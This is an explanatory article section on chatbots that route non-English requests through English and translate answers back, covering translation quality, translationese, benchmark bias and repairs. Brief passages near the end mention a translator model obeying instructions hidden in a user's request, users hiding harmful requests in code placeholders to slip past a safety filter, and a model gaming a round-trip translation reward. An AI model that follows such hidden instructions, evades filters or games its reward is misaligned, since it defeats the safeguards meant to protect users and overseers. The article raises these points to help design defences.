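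*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating texts through a series of languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, averaged 91.0 on high-resource languages and 75.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored only 43.7. Errors build up over several translations, so a single answer would be less affected, but a model can evidently do well on standard tests and still write some languages poorly.

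Open-ended answers are harder to score. Goldenberg and Aizenberg (2024) explain in *Pre-translation vs. direct inference in multilingual LLM applications* that the usual measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which works differently from language to language. The reference is often a phrase from the original text, which a model given only a translation doesn't have.

Intrator and colleagues also translated the reference answers and the direct answers into English and scored everything in English, which removes the effect of translating an answer back into the user's language. In Russian, PaLM2-L's advantage from direct inference on one question-answering test fell from 7.2 points to 0.5, so most of that advantage had come from the return translation or the scoring. Direct inference still led on that test when averaged over ten languages, by 86.7 to 83.1. It also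 led on a second question-answering test (85.2 to 81.9) and on news summaries (29.5 to 28.3).

Those results slightly understate the case for direct inference. Its answers now had to go through a translator, and the researchers had removed some of the worst translations by dropping questions whose reference answer no longer appeared in the translated text. But even these tests reward short phrases and summaries that match a reference, and don't measure whether a farmer who asks about weevils gets advice that works.

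### Why tests translated from English favor translation

Many multilingual tests are translations from English. Etxaniz and colleagues acknowledge that human translators created all five tests they used, which can distort results for methods that rely on machine translation. They would have preferred tests that speakers wrote in their own languages, but these are scarce.

The bias can arise in several ways. A Swahili question translated from English has an English equivalent, so a translator can often recover something close to the original. It is unlikely to contain Swahili puns, slang or spelling mistakes. It may concern American law or school subjects that English text covers best. The model may also have seen the English original during training, in which case translating the question back into English would help it recall the answer.

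Plainly written exam questions may be unusually easy to translate. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested two models on questions from PISA, an international school assessment, in 43 languages. The models did no worse on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Unlike chatbot users, PISA's question writers have good reason to avoid wordplay and local references, because their questions are used in many countries.

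In tests by Wu and colleagues, translation helped with the Global-MMLU questions labeled culturally sensitive at least as much as with the rest. But these questions also come from an exam written in English. They test what a model knows about different cultures, not whether it understands how people in those cultures ask questions.

The bias makes PaLM 2's results more convincing, since the model did better with direct inference even on tests originally written in English. It also leaves the gains in Yoruba and Sinhala less certain, because no one has checked them on questions that speakers of those languages wrote.

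One of the tests Bajpai and colleagues used, ECLeKTic, starts from facts in Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of its 12 languages, rather than from English. It asks about each fact in that language and then in the other 11. Newer models showed no clear improvement on this test. Models transferred facts least well between languages with different scripts, scoring 0.62 on average, compared with 0.79 between languages that share a script. If a model learned a local fact from Hebrew text, translating a Hebrew speaker's question about it into English could make the fact harder to recall.

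## What is lost when the answer is translated back?

Under full English routing, the user reads a translation of the chatbot's answer. Translating from English into a language such as Swahili is usually harder than translating into English, and an accurate translation can still sound stiff. The translation can also miss details of the user's message, such as a polite form of address, that the English version never contained. Giving the return translator the original request fixes some of these problems. Having the chatbot write the final answer in the user's language fixes more of them, but gives up much of the safety gained by answering in English.

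### Why is translating out of English harder?

To translate Swahili into English, a language model has to understand Swahili and write English. It was trained on so much English that its sentences will usually be fluent, and it can often infer the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the rest of the sentence. Translating English into Swahili is harder because the model has to produce every Swahili word, with the right prefixes. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a "generation bottleneck", in which models partly understand many languages that they can't write reliably.

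Two common measures compare a translation with a human one. chrF++ gives a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of characters and words the two share, so it penalizes a good translation that uses different words. XCOMET-XXL is a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a translation, and researchers often report its scores on the same scale.

In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) tested how well a small model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, translates in both directions. They then trained it on 1,000 translated sentence pairs, plus additional pairs the model made by translating 40,000 untranslated sentences in each language. Researchers also call this training technique back-translation, but it is unrelated to translating an answer back for a user. The table shows scores on Flores-200, a standard set of test sentences, for Swahili and for Odia, a language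 of eastern India.

| Language and model | XCOMET-XXL, out of English | XCOMET-XXL, into English | chrF++, out of English | chrF++, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, before training | 35.1 | 59.2 | 38.9 | 48.5 |
| Swahili, after training | 56.8 | 63.4 | 45.8 | 50.6 |
| Odia, before training | 20.8 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 19.4 |
| Odia, after training | 44.4 | 52.0 | 24.8 | 43.1 |

The trained model still translated better into English than out of it in both languages. The untrained model was close to useless in Odia, and its higher XCOMET-XXL score out of English means little because that measure doesn't account for which language a translation is in. In another experiment, the model learned from its own translations until 99% of its supposed Odia translations contained no Odia letters. XCOMET-XXL still gave those translations scores between 29.6 and 42.3.

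Even chrF++ scores in the two directions aren't strictly comparable. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) points out that Chinese, for example, gets low scores because each character carries more information. Comparing two models translating in the same direction is safer. The next table does this for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, using chrF++ scores from *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026).

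| Language | 30B model, out of English | 4B model, out of English | 30B model, into English | 4B model, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57.6 | 53.4 | 62.6 | 61.4 |
| Czech | 50.2 | 41.3 | 55.1 | 52.8 |
| Russian | 49.3 | 45.7 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| Tamil | 39.3 | 19.1 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Chinese | 26.3 | 24.9 | 55.6 | 54.4 |

Switching to the smaller model lowers scores by about 20 points from English into Tamil but only 6 from Tamil into English. For German, the corresponding drops are about 4 points and 1 point. A developer who uses a small translator to save money would therefore lose quality mostly when translating the answer back, especially in languages with less training text. A version of the 4B model that reasons before it translates scored 34.2 into Tamil, though the reasoning would add delay. *LingBench++* (2025) also found that scores for translation out of English were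 lower on average and fell more when data was scarce.

A chatbot's answer is usually longer than the single sentences in these tests. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) tested translation of health texts, ten sentences at a time, between English and Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-4o rated the translations' fluency from 1 to 5, and the multilingual model Aya-101 averaged 3.4 when translating into English and 2.3 when translating from English. Human raters compared two versions of another model, one trained on single sentences and one on longer passages, on translations into four African languages. Each version did better on the length of text it was trained on, so the best translator for streaming an answer sentence by sentence may not be the best for translating the whole answer at once.

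### Text that reads as translated

Translationese is text that is grammatical but reads as a translation, usually because it follows the original too literally. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that translated a German phrase as "gain more quality of life", where an English speaker would write "improve the quality of life".

The researchers had three expert translators mark such wording in translated articles and forum posts, and counted a document as noticeably unnatural if more than a fifth of it was marked. By that standard, 45.0% of the English-to-Chinese translations and 51.1% of the German-to-English ones were unnatural, averaged over nine combinations of model and prompt. All three languages have plenty of training text, so scarce data can't be the main cause. Li and colleagues blame the examples models learn to translate from, since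 more than a third of those they sampled had the same fault.

A chatbot that writes directly in the user's language can sound translated too. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish original European Parliament speeches from human translations, then ran it on similar text generated by two language models.

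| Text | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| German, written directly | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| German, translated from people's English speeches | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish, written directly | 56.6% | 34.7% |
| Spanish, translated from people's English speeches | 99.6% | 95.3% |

The percentages are the shares of text that the classifier labeled as translated. Writing directly seems to reduce translationese without removing it. The study also reproduced the last step of full English routing by having the models write in English and running the result through Google Translate. Llama's Spanish text unexpectedly looked less translated when produced this way than when Llama wrote in Spanish. That may be a quirk of the classifier, which treats frequent use of *el* ("the") as a sign of translation. Llama's Spanish used the word less than half as often as people do.

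Readers may not notice everything a classifier detects, such as a slightly unusual frequency of the German word *auch* ("also"). A native speaker who read a sample of Gemini's direct German labeled none of it as translated. However, the reported percentages suggest that the sample had only about eight sentences of each kind, and the annotators were among the paper's authors.

Automatic judges may miss translationese that people would notice. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gave language models pairs of Swedish sentences, one worded by a person and one by a machine translator. Most models preferred the machine translation in most pairs, even where the translationese was obvious. A developer who relies on a model to grade translated answers could overlook stiff wording or even reward it.

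### How people rate the translations

In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), experts rated 300 translated medical samples in each of six languages on a five-point scale. French averaged 4.80 for fluency and 4.93 for accuracy, Swahili 4.48 and 4.41, and Yoruba 3.86 and 3.74. The Yoruba scores are the least certain, because the two experts agreed on whether a sample's fluency was low, middling or high only 60.3% of the time.

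*Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and machine translations of medical documents into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. The human translations scored 4.33 for fluency and the machine translations 3.86. The gap in accuracy was smaller (4.53 and 4.18). *HealMed* (2026) had better results for machine translation, with an average fluency of 4.71 over eight languages and 4.57 in Swahili. Its reviewers changed only 1.8% of the words in the Swahili translations but 12.1% in the German ones, even though the German ones had higher ratings. Different experts judged each language, and some may edit more than others.

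Medical text mostly needs to be clear, but readers may care more about style in other kinds of text. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations. They cited smoothness as a strength in 19 of 30 responses about the human translations and 11 of 30 about the machine translations.

None of these texts were chatbot answers. *ASHABot* (2024) comes closer. It describes a working chatbot that translates its answers into Hindi for community health workers in Rajasthan. Pilot users found its Hindi "too pure", so the developers tried a second translator. Staff at a partner organization rated 26 answers from each translator on a scale of 1 (very easy to understand) to 5 (very hard). GPT-4's translations averaged 1.58 and Microsoft Azure's averaged 1.92. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were so few answers and the ratings varied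 so much.

No published study appears to have asked native speakers to compare whole back-translated answers with answers that the same chatbot wrote directly. *MENLO* (2025) offers a way to do this, in which native speakers of 47 language varieties rated pairs of chatbot responses for fluency, tone, how well the tone suited the local culture, and the accuracy of local facts. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, compared whole conversations between chatbots and simulated users, and report that those written directly in a language were more culturally appropriate than translated ones.

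### What the English version leaves out

Some requests have a different correct answer once someone translates them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, express this with two functions, where f solves a task and g translates. Translation is harmless if:

**g(f(x)) = f(g(x))**

Solving an arithmetic problem and then translating the solution gives the same result as translating the problem and then solving it. The order matters for puns, and for cover letters, which follow different conventions in Japanese and English.

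Suppose a bakery owner in Argentina writes: "Soy la dueña de la panadería Pan Comido. ¿Podría revisar la fórmula =SUMA(B2:B9) y escribir una nota para avisarle a una clienta que sus facturas están listas?" She wants the chatbot to check a spreadsheet formula and write a note telling a customer that her pastries are ready.

The translator produces this English prompt: "I own the Piece of Cake bakery. Could you check the formula =SUM(B2:B9) and write a note telling a customer that her pastries are ready?" The chatbot confirms the formula and writes a note that begins "Dear customer". The table shows what happens to five details in these translations, which are invented but plausible.

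| Detail | Original | English | Returned Spanish | Where the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | *podría* (polite "could you") | "you" | *puedes* (familiar "you can") | Translating the request |
| Gender | *una clienta* (a woman) | "Dear customer" | *Estimado cliente* (a man) | Writing the note in English |
| Name and wordplay | *Pan Comido* | "Piece of Cake" | *Pedazo de Pastel* | The name on the way in, the pun on the way back |
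| The user's own term | *facturas* | "pastries" | *pasteles* (cakes) | Translating the answer |
| Code | =SUMA(B2:B9) | =SUM(B2:B9) | =SUM(B2:B9) | Translating the request |

*Pan comido* literally means "eaten bread" and is an idiom for something easy, so "Piece of Cake" is a clever translation. But in Spanish, *Pedazo de Pastel* means only a slice of cake, and it isn't the name of her shop. The formula now causes an error because the Spanish version of Excel calls the function SUMA. A return translator that receives only the English answer would have to guess these details.

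In ASHABot's pilot, the translator turned "ASHA", the term for the health workers who use the chatbot, into "hope", and the chatbot then replied that it didn't know the answer. Mendonça and colleagues point out that "funk" in Portuguese typically means *funk carioca*, a Brazilian style, while in English it means a North American style from the 1960s. If the chatbot answers about the wrong music, translating the answer back can't fix that. *Is Translation All You Need?* (2025) found that prompts in the user's own language worked better for tasks that depend on culture.

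### Repairing the losses

The simplest remedy is to give the return translator the original request along with the English answer. The translator then has the bakery owner's own words, including *podría*, *clienta* and *facturas*. Many dedicated translation systems accept only the text to be translated, so this usually requires a general language model. Such a model might follow instructions that a user has hidden in the request, so the pipeline should check the translated answer as well as the English one.

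ASHABot's developers used the original text at an earlier stage, when the chatbot writes its answer. In their tests, GPT-4 gave 35 "I don't know" replies when it received only the English translation of each question, and 32 when it received the Hindi, with or without the English. Including the Hindi may have helped slightly.

The pipeline can protect code and names, such as =SUMA(B2:B9) and *Pan Comido*, by replacing them with placeholders before translation and restoring them afterwards. The safety filter has to check the text before the replacement, or a user could hide a harmful request inside something that looks like code. Names are harder to protect, because some languages add endings to them and others use a different script. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025), GPT-3.5 left "American Eagle Outfitters" in Latin letters in the middle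 of a Hindi sentence. For a user's own terms, a developer can give both translators a glossary that defines *facturas* as pastries for this bakery.

Stiff wording needs a different solution. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish its own translations, the share of noticeably unnatural documents fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for natural wording in the original translation prompt didn't reliably help. Polishing adds delay because it requires another model call. A better translator may avoid some of the problem. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), professional translators marked errors in translations by Google's specialized TranslateGemma and the general model Gemma 3, and TranslateGemma did clearly better for most language pairs.

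The most thorough remedy is to have the chatbot write the final answer in the user's language, working from the original request and its own English draft. It could then address the bakery owner politely and keep her pun. But this remedy gives up the protection of answering in English, which cut attack success in low-resource languages by about 85% in the two small models in *English as Defense Proxy*. Checking the English draft first would stop some harmful answers, but the chatbot could still add harmful details while rewriting. The service would need to check the final text too, with a multilingual filter or another translation.

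This remedy also requires a chatbot that writes the language well. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared medical answers in English and Hausa. Five small models that can run on local computers had an average correctness score of 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, where a negative score means harmful answers on average. The first review flagged 5% of their English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers as harmful, though a second review reduced the Hausa figure to 25%. A frontier model wrote fluent Hausa that followed medical guidelines, and none of its answers were flagged. Translating an answer from English might well be safer than answering directly in Hausa for the small models, but it could make a good answer from the frontier model worse.

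### Why a good round trip can hide bad translations

Full English routing translates twice, so errors can compound. If the first translation preserves the meaning of 95% of requests and the second preserves 90% of answers, both succeed in 85.5% of conversations, assuming their errors are independent. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. A translator that gets 98% of sentences right would produce a ten-sentence answer with no mistakes only 82% of the time.

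Developers often test translation by translating an English text into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original. This way, nobody has to read the other language. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), the researchers couldn't find enough qualified raters for all their languages, so an English-speaking annotator graded about 200 back-translations and found only 0.5% bad. But the annotator never saw the text that speakers of those languages would read, and native speakers checked only the Bengali translations.

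Errors in the two directions can cancel out. If the first translator had turned the bakery's *facturas* into "invoices", which is what the word means in most Spanish-speaking countries, the second would have turned "invoices" back into *facturas*. The translation would look correct even though the chatbot had written a note about a bill.

A translator that fails to translate can also score well. In the failed Odia experiment, about a fifth of the outputs were copies of the English source, and translating those back into English would have changed nothing. A capable model can also turn clumsy Swahili into smooth English, so the awkward wording doesn't show in the final text.

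*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* acknowledges that awkward phrasing and the wrong level of formality can disappear when text is translated back, but argues that this is no longer a serious problem. Models ranked in nearly the same order on 480 deliberately difficult cases as on the main test, and when told to translate faithfully, they tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of correcting it. The similar rankings don't show that a native speaker would find the intermediate translation natural. Round-trip scores also correlated closely with users' preferences (0.94), but the comparison covered only six models and seven well-resourced languages.

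A poor round-trip score is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show which translation failed. Gemini 3 Flash produced an acceptable final text 78.5% of the time after a chain through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, but only 40.0% of the time after one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model scored 15.0% on the second chain. A model that failed the second chain might have written bad Quechua, misread good Quechua, or had the same trouble with Guarani.

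Training a translator to improve its round-trip score carries a similar risk. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model for recovering the original English, which it could in principle have done even if the intermediate translation was nonsense. The researchers therefore measured the fluency of the intermediate translation separately and found that it had improved. *CultureGuard* used round trips to check that safety labels survived translation and, as a similar precaution, had a language model rate the translations directly for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format.
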